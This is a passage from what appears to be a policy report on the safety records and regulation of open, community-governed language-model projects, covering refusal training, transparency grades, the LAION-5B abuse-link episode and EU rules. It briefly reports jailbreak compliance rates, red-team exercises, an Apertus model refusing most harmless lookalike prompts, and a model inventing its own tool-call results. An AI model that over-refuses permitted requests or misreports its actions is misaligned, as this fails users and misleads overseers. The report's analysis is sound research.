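Ai2 relies more on teaching its models how to respond. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list three safety collections among the data for the reasoning models:

- CoCoNot (10,227 prompts) covers requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out.
- WildGuard (38,315) mixes harmful and harmless requests.
- WildJailbreak (41,100) contains attempts to trick a model, along with harmless prompts that look similar.

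Together they make up about 3% of the 2.8 million prompts left after quality filtering. Ai2 also filtered WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to remove material tagged as unsafe. By comparison, Apertus 1.5 had about 16,000 refusal examples among 3.7 million in the first stage of post-training, and most of its safety training came later.

Ai2 publishes its models at each stage of training, so outsiders can see when safety improves or gets worse. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports tests of twelve versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. SORRY-Bench and AILuminate are sets of harmful requests, and the figures show how often the model gave an unsafe answer:

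| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version reasons step by step first. Nearly all the improvement in safety came from the first stage of post-training, which used example answers. The next stage, preference training, made both versions less safe. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers about twice as often as it had after the first stage. Think did worse than Instruct throughout, but Ai2 trained the two on different data, so the results don't show that reasoning is the cause.

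Olmo 3 was easier to trick than these figures suggest. Xu and colleagues tested models on a version of HarmBench that combines direct harmful requests with tricks written by people. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 complied with 21.0% of requests. The rate was 26.5% for the smaller version of Apertus 1.5, 29.1% for the larger version, and 39.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B complied with only 1.6%, so a small open model can do much better.

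Olmo 3 also got 49.8% on WMDP's hazardous questions, so an attacker who got past its refusals could recover some hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Apertus's main protection against malicious use is its limited capability rather than its safety training. The same is probably true of Olmo, and this protection will weaken as the models improve.

Refusal training also makes models less useful. After post-training, the smaller Apertus 1.5 refused 81.5% of the prompts in a test made up mostly of harmless requests that look harmful, up from 3.6% after the first stage. The model should refuse some of those prompts, but with an increase that large, it must also have refused many harmless ones.

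Ai2 has paid less attention to safety in some later work. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which introduced a model with a different architecture, states that its developers had not considered how the change affected safety. The newest models in the Olmo family, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, are five base models that are unlikely to add much danger because they have at most 2.7 billion parameters.

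### Gated downloads and the early case for release

Users must accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading Apertus 1.5 from the Hugging Face Hub. This step records their agreement and gives the project a way to send them updates. It does little to prevent misuse, because a malicious user can click to accept. The Apache 2.0 licence also lets anyone upload a copy elsewhere without the same requirement.

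EleutherAI used to argue for release in more general terms. In 2021 its co-founder Connor Leahy gave the group's reasons in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* He argued that OpenAI had already shown how to build such models when it described GPT-3, so withholding an open version would prevent little harm. He also argued that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study.

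This is now mainly of historical interest, because EleutherAI's models of that time were very weak by today's standards. The research argument has held up well; *Deep Ignorance*, for example, required full access to a model's weights and training data. The argument about harm was weaker even then, because OpenAI could cut off people who misused GPT-3.

EleutherAI has since taken a more cautious position. O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models from their experiments, including unfiltered ones, reasoning that these were less capable than existing open models of similar size. But they call for more ways to monitor and reduce the risks of open models after release.

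### Who does the testing?

Projects with few safety staff have relied heavily on government bodies. For *Deep Ignorance*, an EleutherAI researcher led the filtering and pre-training, and a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute led the attacks on the finished models. The project also relied on outside computing power. The company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters, and the attacks ran on Isambard, a British public supercomputer.

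Two Swiss government bodies received Apertus 1.5 before its release. Spiez Laboratory, which specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had access to test the model for weapons knowledge, and the defence department's Cyber-Defence Campus looked at overall risk. A small project could hardly hire that expertise. But the published results don't separate these bodies' findings from the project's own, so readers mostly have to trust the project's summary.

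About 50 engineers and experts from fifteen other organisations tried out the Apertus weights a month before release to see whether the models worked with their software. They found problems that the project had missed, including a model that made up the results of its own tool calls. This is a good use of a community, although giving so many people the weights makes an early leak more likely.

Volunteers can also look for ways to misuse a model. In August 2024, according to Ai2, the hacker convention DEF CON hosted a live exercise in attacking OLMo, run with the Digital Safety Research Institute. Hackers can find tricks that a small team wouldn't think of, but few of them can judge whether an answer about a pathogen is correct.

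The detailed results for Olmo 3 come from outside researchers who tested it after its release. Ai2 can use these results to improve its next model, but they came too late to affect the decision to release Olmo 3.

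## How do their records compare with those of companies?

Community-governed projects have usually scored better than companies on how much they publish about their models. These scores are a poor guide to safety because graders awarded points mostly for disclosure. Two well-known failures in open projects, a dataset that linked to child abuse images and a chatbot that lasted two days, closely resemble failures at companies.

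### Stanford's grades from 2023

In June 2023, a day after the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford graded ten model providers against it in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023). They counted 22 requirements for such providers and chose the 12 they could check from public information. Each was worth up to four points, for a maximum of 48. The two lead authors scored every provider separately and agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

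The Decoder reported that BigScience's BLOOM came first and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX second. The other totals below come from Tech Brew (2023) and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023).

| Model | Developer | Score out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience and Hugging Face | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | 27 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 25 |
| LLaMA | Meta | 21 |
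| Claude | Anthropic | 7 |
| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | 5 |

EleutherAI earned 19 of the 20 points for data and computing but only 10 of the 28 for the model itself and its deployment. Google earned 11 of the 12 points for deployment but 16 of the 36 for everything else. Bommasani and colleagues think this difference follows from how developers release their models. Open developers tend to value transparency, while a company may see its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability. But a company that controls access can monitor use much more easily.

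BLOOM lost 12 points. *A study by Stanford University*, a post in The Kaitchup newsletter, attributes this mainly to BigScience not listing the EU countries where the model was available, but that requirement was worth only four points. BLOOM must also have lost at least one point on risk, because none of the ten providers explained why it couldn't reduce the remaining risks.

Under the *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance*, a provider could earn one point on risk for each of the following: listing the dangers, listing its safeguards, describing how well they worked and explaining what it couldn't fix. It could therefore earn half the points by writing two lists, even if none of the safeguards worked.

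These grades are out of date. Legislators changed the draft considerably before the Act passed, providers now give much of this information to authorities or business customers rather than to the public, and the graded models are long outdated.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A group led from the same Stanford centre has since published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Developers can score one point for each of 100 disclosures, from the size of the training data to protection for whistleblowers.

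| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score | Community-governed project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | BLOOMZ: 53 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (StarCoder) | StarCoder: 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | None |

BigScience participants trained BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, to follow instructions. The researchers listed BLOOMZ under Hugging Face and credited StarCoder jointly to BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

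Much of the jump in 2024 came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public, but in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. StarCoder's score is therefore partly due to two companies being willing to fill in a long form for the project. BigScience's workshop had closed, so it would have needed a volunteer to fill in the form.

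Wan and colleagues leave out nonprofit and academic developers because their practices "naturally differ from profit-seeking companies". This is partly reasonable, since several items concern sales, large customers and how many people use the developer's products, and a university that has uploaded a model can't answer most of them. But it means the index no longer compares companies with community-governed projects. StarCoder's score of 85 can't substitute for a current one, because 55 of the 100 items were new in 2025 and only nine stayed the same.

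Every developer in the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a company, which helps to separate openness from governance. The five that release open weights averaged about 50 points, against 35 for the eight that don't. Most of that gap comes from IBM, without which the open developers average about 39. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, which shows that a company can publish its weights and very little else. IBM's score of 95 also makes it hard to argue that disclosure requires a nonprofit or a committee of volunteers.

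### Grades for training-data summaries

The best current comparison covers a much narrower subject. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires. In *Methodology*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) list 242 questions, each weighted from 1 to 25 by how important they judged it to be. The answers produce two percentage scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

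By early December 2026 the lab had graded 64 summaries. These scores come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | 97 | 97 |
| Apertus, first version | Swiss AI Initiative | 90 | 97 |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | 90 | 95 |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 89 | 71 |
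| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 81 | 85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 | 53 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 | 49 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 32 | 24 |

The Swiss, French and Polish projects are far ahead of the largest companies. But Pleias, a French start-up, ranks first, so again a company can do this well if it wants to. Doing well in one comparison doesn't guarantee doing well in another. IBM has the highest score in the history of the Stanford index, yet four of its models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries.

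The method favours community-governed projects in two ways. First, a developer that bought no data and used none from its customers gets full marks for transparency on those subjects by saying so, as the Swiss AI Initiative did for Apertus. OpenAI, which has millions of customers' conversations to account for, scored 74 for transparency on user data. Second, the lab grades only the summaries it can find. It found none for Ai2 or EleutherAI, so they have no grade, which looks better than a low one.

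Blankvoort and colleagues assume that a summary is accurate unless it contradicts itself. A developer that left out an embarrassing dataset could therefore get an excellent grade. Even a complete summary doesn't affect how a model behaves. The summary for Apertus 1.5 scored 86 and 96, but the model complied with more than a quarter of the harmful requests in its developers' own tests.

### LAION-5B

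LAION, the German nonprofit in the Hamburg copyright case, published LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset contains about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each paired with text, but not the images themselves. Developers download the images from these links and train image generators on them. 404 Media reported that the company Stability AI funded the dataset and that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses it.

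In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he reported 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million. He relied largely on hashes, short codes that identify a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes for known abuse images, so a researcher can check for a match without looking at the picture.

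LAION had filtered its data for such material before publishing it, but the filters missed these links. According to 404 Media, its leaders had acknowledged in public chats that abuse images might get into their datasets.

On December 19, 2023, LAION took the dataset offline, calling this a temporary step taken "in an abundance of caution" (LAION, 2023). LAION urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from Bloomberg a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is fair, because security researchers normally warn the people who can fix a problem before they tell the press.

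The repair took a little over eight months. According to LAION (2024), the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Thiel supplied hashes. LAION compared these with hashes of its own images that it had computed in early 2023 for a different purpose. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B on August 30, 2024. Many of the other 1,228 links were probably dead by then.

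LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only images that its partners already knew about. The hashes match only exact copies, so they miss any picture that has been resized. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 links and the Canadian centre's 14 million matched 1,129, while Thiel's 3,114 matched 1,714. The two organisations' lists can therefore account for at most 1,147 of the links. Without the hashes from Thiel, an outsider who had searched this particular dataset, hash matching would have missed almost half of them.

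LAION then had to help other people clean their copies of the dataset without publishing a list of links to abuse images. It had also removed about 65 million other links that its software rated as very probably unsafe. Anyone with the old dataset can delete every link missing from the new one, and the links to abuse images are hidden among the millions of others.

None of this affects copies of the old version that people have kept, or models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford researchers wanted anyone with a training set derived from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reported that the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the Hugging Face Hub at about the time the repaired dataset came out.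 By then the model had been public for almost two years, and copies are still in circulation.

Some companies made the same mistake and Google avoided it, so being a company was not enough to prevent it. Stability AI and Runway built public models on LAION's data. Google used an earlier LAION dataset for its first Imagen image generator, but decided in 2022 not to release the model after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in the data. Google had staff to audit the data and could keep the model to itself.

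Openness seems to have mattered more than governance. Thiel could find the abuse images because the list of links was public, but anyone could download them for the same reason. He thought a dataset like this should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made it at all. A company with a private dataset wouldn't have spread the links, but no outsider could have discovered the images either, and it's impossible to say how many companies have trained on similar ones. Even the new summaries don't always help, since the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention the removal of CSAM.

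### Lucie

Lucie was a French language model from OpenLLM-France, a consortium led by the software company Linagora. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) also lists researchers from two French public laboratories, LORIA and CEA List, among the developers. The French state helped pay for the project through its France 2030 investment programme. GENCI's *Lucie-7B* (2025) describes the aim as a truly open alternative to English-dominated AI that would comply with ethical and legal rules.

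The consortium opened the chatbot Lucie to the public on January 23, 2025 for a trial meant to last a month, according to Le Bonbon's *“Lucie,” the French AI supported by the government, shut down* (2025). Linagora closed it on January 25. According to Sugy's *Œufs de vache, erreurs de calcul* (Le Figaro, 2025), users had found that Lucie failed at simple sums, described the taste of cow's eggs, put the weight of the holes in a Gruyère cheese at 10 to 20 grams, and talked like Adolf Hitler when asked.

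Linagora apologised the same evening. It called Lucie an academic research project whose training to follow instructions was only partly finished, and said it had been wrong to think it could put the chatbot online anyway. It admitted that it should have warned users about the model's limits and had got carried away by its enthusiasm. Linagora also blamed the smaller choice of data available to a project that uses only French and openly licensed text, but the unfinished training better explains Lucie's answer about cow's eggs.

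Meta had made a very similar mistake two years earlier, in November 2022, when it put Galactica, a language model for scientists, on a public website. The model wrote confident articles about things that had never happened, including a history of bears in space, and Meta closed the site after three days. Unlike Linagora, Meta had warned users that its model could invent things, but the warning made little difference to the reception. Both organisations could act quickly because they ran the websites themselves.

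Governance explains part of what happened to Lucie. Linagora opened the chatbot partly to collect examples of instructions from users, which a richer company could have paid people to write. Public funding also raised expectations. An account run by the education ministry, which wasn't yet a partner in the project, announced that Lucie should be adapted for education during 2025, so people judged an unfinished experiment as a future teaching tool.

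The damage was mostly to the project's reputation. The European Open Source AI Index's *Lucie* records that the consortium had released a new version by February. OpenLLM France was evidently much better at documenting a model than at deciding when to show one to the public. It also made Luciole, whose training-data summary has one of the highest grades in Dublin.

### Few cases and weaker models

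Two failures can't show whether community-governed projects fail more or less often than companies. Both became known because they were newsworthy, but a small project whose model gives bad advice to a few hundred people will rarely make the news.

Some cases are hard to classify as company or community projects. Linagora, which ran the chatbot and took the blame, is a company. Two companies led BigCode, and Stanford listed BLOOMZ under Hugging Face. Counting all of these as company projects would remove some of the best scores and one of the failures from the community side.

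The projects with good grades also chose to be visible. The Swiss AI Initiative, for instance, worked with the Dublin researchers on its summary. The tables leave out any project that closed after two months or never answered inquiries, but they include the large companies whether or not they cooperate.

A lack of known harm is weak evidence too, because far fewer people use these models. Suppose a company's model has a billion users, an open project's model has a million, and each causes one serious incident for every ten million users. The company would have about 100 incidents and the project would probably have none, although both models are equally dangerous to each user.

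The comparison is even harder because most of these models are much less capable than the best ones from companies. Their clean record on catastrophic misuse is therefore only weak evidence that the projects are run well.

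## Should the rules be changed to fit these projects, and how?

The case for change is strongest on who does the safety work and who pays for it. It makes sense to exempt projects that earn nothing from paperwork, but much less sense to exempt them from safety tests, since a model can do the same harm whoever trained it. Testing institutes, computing centres and companies that use open models could take on some duties that a group of universities or volunteers can't carry out.

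### The same duties for every developer

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, performed nearly as well as the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using such models. Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Nous Research and Prime Intellect.

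The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They write that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, which makes a clear recent case for treating all developers alike. He opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposes that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing" before release. He also doubts that wide access always favours defenders, because in biology someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon,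 while the defence would take years.

The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests, because the letter mainly argues against bans and also favours rigorous evaluation. They differ on whether the law should require testing before release. The Centre for Future Generations, which is friendlier to openness than Amodei, also wants the degree of release to depend on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes another open letter, signed that week by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, about slowing automated AI research.

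An obvious objection to Amodei's proposal is that Anthropic sells closed models and can afford the tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also points out that the most instructive recent incident involved OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking ability, not open-weight models. That is a good reason to test closed models too, and Amodei already accepts that they should be tested.

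The objection about cost is stronger for universities and volunteers. Amodei answers it in part by welcoming industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia. With that exemption, applying the same rules to companies and community-governed projects would exempt nearly all of the latter today. But a regulator needs to identify less capable models before anyone has tested them, and the usual proxy, training compute, has flaws.

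### Wider exemptions for non-commercial work

The fullest case for lighter rules is in a position paper by EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future. They published it on July 26, 2023, to influence the final negotiations on the AI Act (GitHub, *How to get AI regulation right for open source*, 2023). At the time, the European Parliament wanted duties for all "foundation models", its term for large general models, and seemed to deny them the open-source exemption it proposed for other components.

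The coalition objected to a "one-size-fits-all approach requiring full control of the development chain". It gave four examples from Parliament's text:

- A quality management system needs a final product to aim at, and staff who know both the law and the technology. A typical volunteer project has neither.
- Independent auditors cost money.
- Only the computing centre can accurately record how much energy a training run used.
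- Somebody has to keep the documentation for ten years. EleutherAI was itself just a group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

The coalition also argued that openness lets outsiders do some of a regulator's work. When the portrait app Lensa produced sexualised images of women, a reporter could look for the cause because the app used Stable Diffusion and LAION had published the dataset used to train that model. She found images in the dataset that made such output more likely.

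But this kind of scrutiny comes after release, when it is too late to recall anything. The links to child abuse images in the same dataset, for example, were found after it had been released. Being non-commercial also doesn't make a model safer, and a company could pay a nonprofit to release a model that the company then uses.

The coalition accepted that every foundation model on the market should meet baseline requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, and it never asked for a complete exemption. The heavier duties would apply to models that are commercially deployed or exceed a threshold that the AI Office would set and review.

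The final Act granted some of the coalition's five requests:

| Request in 2023 | Result in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Define "AI component" | Partly granted: the preamble describes the term, but there is no formal definition |
| Keep open collaboration and uploads to public repositories outside the Act | Partly granted: most open-source AI systems are exempt, but general-purpose models are not |
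| Create an AI Office that works with open-source developers | Mostly granted: the office exists, and open-source groups took part in drafting the Code of Practice |
| Let the research exemption cover limited real-world testing | Mostly refused: research before release is exempt, but real-world testing is not |
| Make duties for models proportionate | Mostly granted: the heaviest duties apply only to models with systemic risk |

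The Act doesn't require developers of ordinary open models to assess risks at all, which is less than the coalition had offered. The coalition doesn't deserve all the credit, because GitHub had lobbied on the Act since 2021, and France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on foundation models in late 2023.

These projects still lack a clear statement of when a free release counts as non-commercial. The preamble to the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) offers suitable wording. It states that regular releases do not in themselves make the supply of free software commercial, and that a nonprofit's development of such software is not commercial if all earnings after costs go towards nonprofit aims.

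Adding wording like the Cyber Resilience Act's to the AI Act would help Ai2, whose regular releases currently weaken its claim to be outside the rules. It would also be fairer than New York's exemption for universities, which leaves out research nonprofits. But that wording disregards who financed the software, so it should apply only to models below the systemic-risk threshold. Otherwise, a company could use a nonprofit to avoid the tests.

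### How open-source groups changed the Code of Practice

Lobbying continued after the Act passed, this time over the EU's voluntary code for model providers. Early drafts required an acceptable-use policy and a ban on certain uses. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, this would have forced developers to choose between following the code and being open source, because the standard definition of open source forbids discrimination against any field of use. The initiative also argued that such bans were unenforceable, since anyone who downloads a model can ignore them.

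The initiative raised this in the first round of feedback. When the second draft was no better, the initiative and like-minded organisations wrote to the chairs. The third draft, published on March 11, 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional and exempted open-source developers from having to prohibit certain uses. The final code's copyright terms kept at least part of this change.

Other groups thought the third draft had become too weak. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaigners objected that the draft had moved several risks into a voluntary appendix, including threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

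The two campaigns do not really conflict, because a developer can test whether an image model produces abuse material, and clean its training data, without restricting use in the licence. For an open model, those steps probably protect people better than licence restrictions would, because they work even when users never read the terms.

### A steward instead of a manufacturer

The Cyber Resilience Act has a category called the open-source software steward, which sits between manufacturers, who have full duties, and volunteers, who have none. The Act describes the rules for stewards as a "light-touch and tailor-made regulatory regime". In a mailing-list discussion hosted by the Eclipse Foundation (2025), Olle Johansson said that legislators invented the role because authorities might otherwise have treated software foundations as manufacturers.

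The European Commission describes stewards as legal persons that give sustained support to particular free and open-source software meant for commercial use, and keep it viable. Support can mean hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development. *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, from the law firm BCLP, counts the Eclipse, Linux and Apache foundations as stewards. An individual or an unincorporated group can't be one. Many projects will have no steward. *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, calls this "absolutely fine".

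A steward has four main duties:

- It writes and documents a policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities.
- It cooperates with the authorities and gives them the policy on request.
- It reports vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it takes part in developing the software.
- It reports severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, and informs users.

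Stewards cannot be given administrative fines for any breach of the Cyber Resilience Act, although an authority can order them to correct it. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to BCLP.

Nobody knows yet how well the Cyber Resilience Act's steward role works. The Act's reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and its main obligations follow in December 2027, according to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*. Rybczynska (2025) wrote in *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* that many questions remained about what stewards are responsible for. The Commission published guidance on the role the following July.

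### Would the steward role suit a model project?

There doesn't seem to be a detailed proposal to extend the steward role to AI models, but parts of the role would fit well. EleutherAI, Ai2 and Charles University are all legal persons that support models other people can use commercially. As stewards, they would keep the records, publish the training-data summary and answer correspondence, without facing a possible €15 million fine for a paperwork error.

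The role could also resolve the stand-off over BLOOM. Hugging Face has reason not to name itself as BLOOM's provider, but it might agree to be the steward of a model that somebody else made. The definition should be changed slightly so that an organisation can adopt an abandoned model, because a steward has to give sustained support and nobody has given BLOOM that since the workshop closed.

The comparison with software doesn't hold for dangerous capabilities. When developers find a security flaw in a program, they publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. Developers can't remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that people already have, and someone who wants to misuse the model won't install an update.

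A steward's duties can also be light because the manufacturer that later uses the software has heavy ones. A company that builds free software into a product must check the software first, then fix any vulnerability it finds and report it to the maintainers. But a criminal who downloads a model is not making a product, so nobody checks the model after it leaves the steward.

A supporter of the role could reply that the law might simply add a duty to have the model tested before release. That duty would work only if a sanction backed it. Since stewards don't pay fines, the obvious sanction is a power to delay the release until the tests are complete.

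### Moving duties to funders, hosts and companies

A duty should go to whoever can carry it out. The coalition argues that only the computing centre can keep energy records, and similar reasoning applies to security. If the unreleased weights are on a supercomputing centre's disks, the centre's staff can guard them better than a working group spread over several countries can.

A public funder could do this without new legislation by attaching conditions to its grants. *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026), by the co-founder of Mozilla, proposes that publicly funded projects in Europe should at least meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and that projects that go beyond it should get more money and computing time. It also proposes that the AI Office, or a similar body, publish criteria for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, so that companies can't claim the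 exemptions for models that are open only in name.

Baker's conditions concern openness, but a funder could also require a test for dangerous capabilities. Few organisations would have to apply such a condition, because training a model at the 10^25 FLOP threshold takes more than five million GPU hours, and not many public centres could give that many to one project.

The weakness of this approach is that a computing centre lacks expertise in pathogens. If it became liable for the models trained on its machines, it might donate less computing time, or donate only to teams with a long record. Its duty should therefore be limited to confirming that a competent body has tested the model before the centre hands over the final weights. It would not be responsible for the results.

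Hosting sites can do less, since a site like the Hugging Face Hub has far too many models to test them all. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market. It would be reasonable to require hosts to remove a model, and recognisable copies of it, when an authority gives a good reason.

Companies that build products on open models should report incidents in those products, because they have revenue and can see how customers use what they sell. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses how the Act already divides duties among providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. But duties on companies don't affect someone who runs the weights privately, so they can't replace a test before release.

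### Public help with compliance

Most public requests from open-source groups are for help building models. The signatories of the July 2026 letter want more computing power for researchers and public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* reports that a November 2025 letter to the EU made similar requests for funding, computing and data. Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* lists EleutherAI, LAION, Hugging Face and Linagora among the signatories.

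Shared evaluation tools would help projects comply, but projects also need experts. EleutherAI and the Apertus team got some from the British and Swiss government bodies that worked with them. A less well-connected project might not get the same help.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a better model for this too. It lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes for assessing the security of free software. Users, public administrations or companies that build on the software can start and finance an assessment, so the developers don't have to pay. Under a similar programme for AI, a ministry that wanted to use Apertus could pay for a safety test and publish the main findings, and every other user would benefit.

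When taxpayers are already paying to train a publicly funded model, it makes little sense to leave out the safety tests, though some will ask why they should pay for a developer's compliance. Capacity is a more serious problem, because an institute with a few dozen specialists may reasonably prioritize the most capable models, which come from companies. Baker likewise argues that European investment must cover expertise and lasting institutions as well as technology.

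Public help also reaches only developers who ask for it. A developer who doesn't want to know what a model can do won't request a free test, so help works best alongside a duty.

### Twelve universities and one large model

Suppose twelve European universities train a model with 100 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. That takes 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the systemic-risk threshold. A public supercomputing centre donates the computing time, about six million H100 hours, worth some $12 million at $2 an hour. One university coordinates the project. The consortium plans to release the weights under Apache 2.0 and will earn nothing from them.

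Under present EU law the coordinating university is probably the provider, and it loses the open-source exemption because of the presumed systemic risk. It could contest the presumption by pointing out that Meta used about 3.5 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B back in 2024, but the duties would apply in the meantime. The options would divide the work as follows:

| Option | What the coordinating university owes | What others owe | Who must ensure testing before release |
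|---|---|---|---|
| Present EU law | All documents and all systemic-risk duties, with fines | Companies answer for their own products | The university |
| Same testing duty for all capable models | A safety test, if the model is capable enough | As now | The university, or nobody if the model is too weak |
| Complete exemption for non-commercial work | Nothing | As now | Nobody |
| The coalition's plan of 2023 | Baseline documents and a risk assessment, plus heavier duties above the threshold | As now | The university |
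| Steward role | A safety policy, cooperation and incident reports, without fines | Companies check the model before using it | Nobody, unless the law adds this duty |
| Duties moved to others | Records and access for testers | The centre guards the weights, hosts remove models on notice, companies report incidents | The computing centre |
| Public help | The same as now | A public institute tests for free | The university, using the institute's results |

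The coalition's plan would hardly help this consortium if the threshold stayed at 10^25 FLOP. Amodei's plan might help more, even though he is asking for mandatory tests, because a university model well behind the leading ones could be exempt altogether.

The consortium could also easily avoid the systemic-risk duties under present law by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 18 trillion, which would bring the total down to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The university would then have those duties only if the Commission designated the model, and it would regain the open-source exemption. The model would be almost exactly as dangerous. A law that relies on compute has to draw a sharp line somewhere, but the line would matter less if a basic test were free and routine for large models on both sides of it.

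Combining options would suit the consortium better than any single one. A public institute would test the model, including a version with its refusals removed. The computing centre would hand over the final weights only after confirming that the institute had done the test and had not advised against release. The coordinating university would act as steward, keeping the records and passing on incident reports. It could be fined only if it concealed or falsified something.

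The other eleven universities would have no obligations to the regulator, but before training starts they should agree to share the coordinator's costs and accept any decision not to release the model. These terms are much easier to negotiate before the model exists.

This arrangement depends on a single centre holding the weights, so it wouldn't work for a training network like Covenant's. The company that organises such a network should keep the full duties of a provider. If its model might be dangerous, it would have to test checkpoints during training and be able to stop the run, or split the model among contributors, as Agora does.
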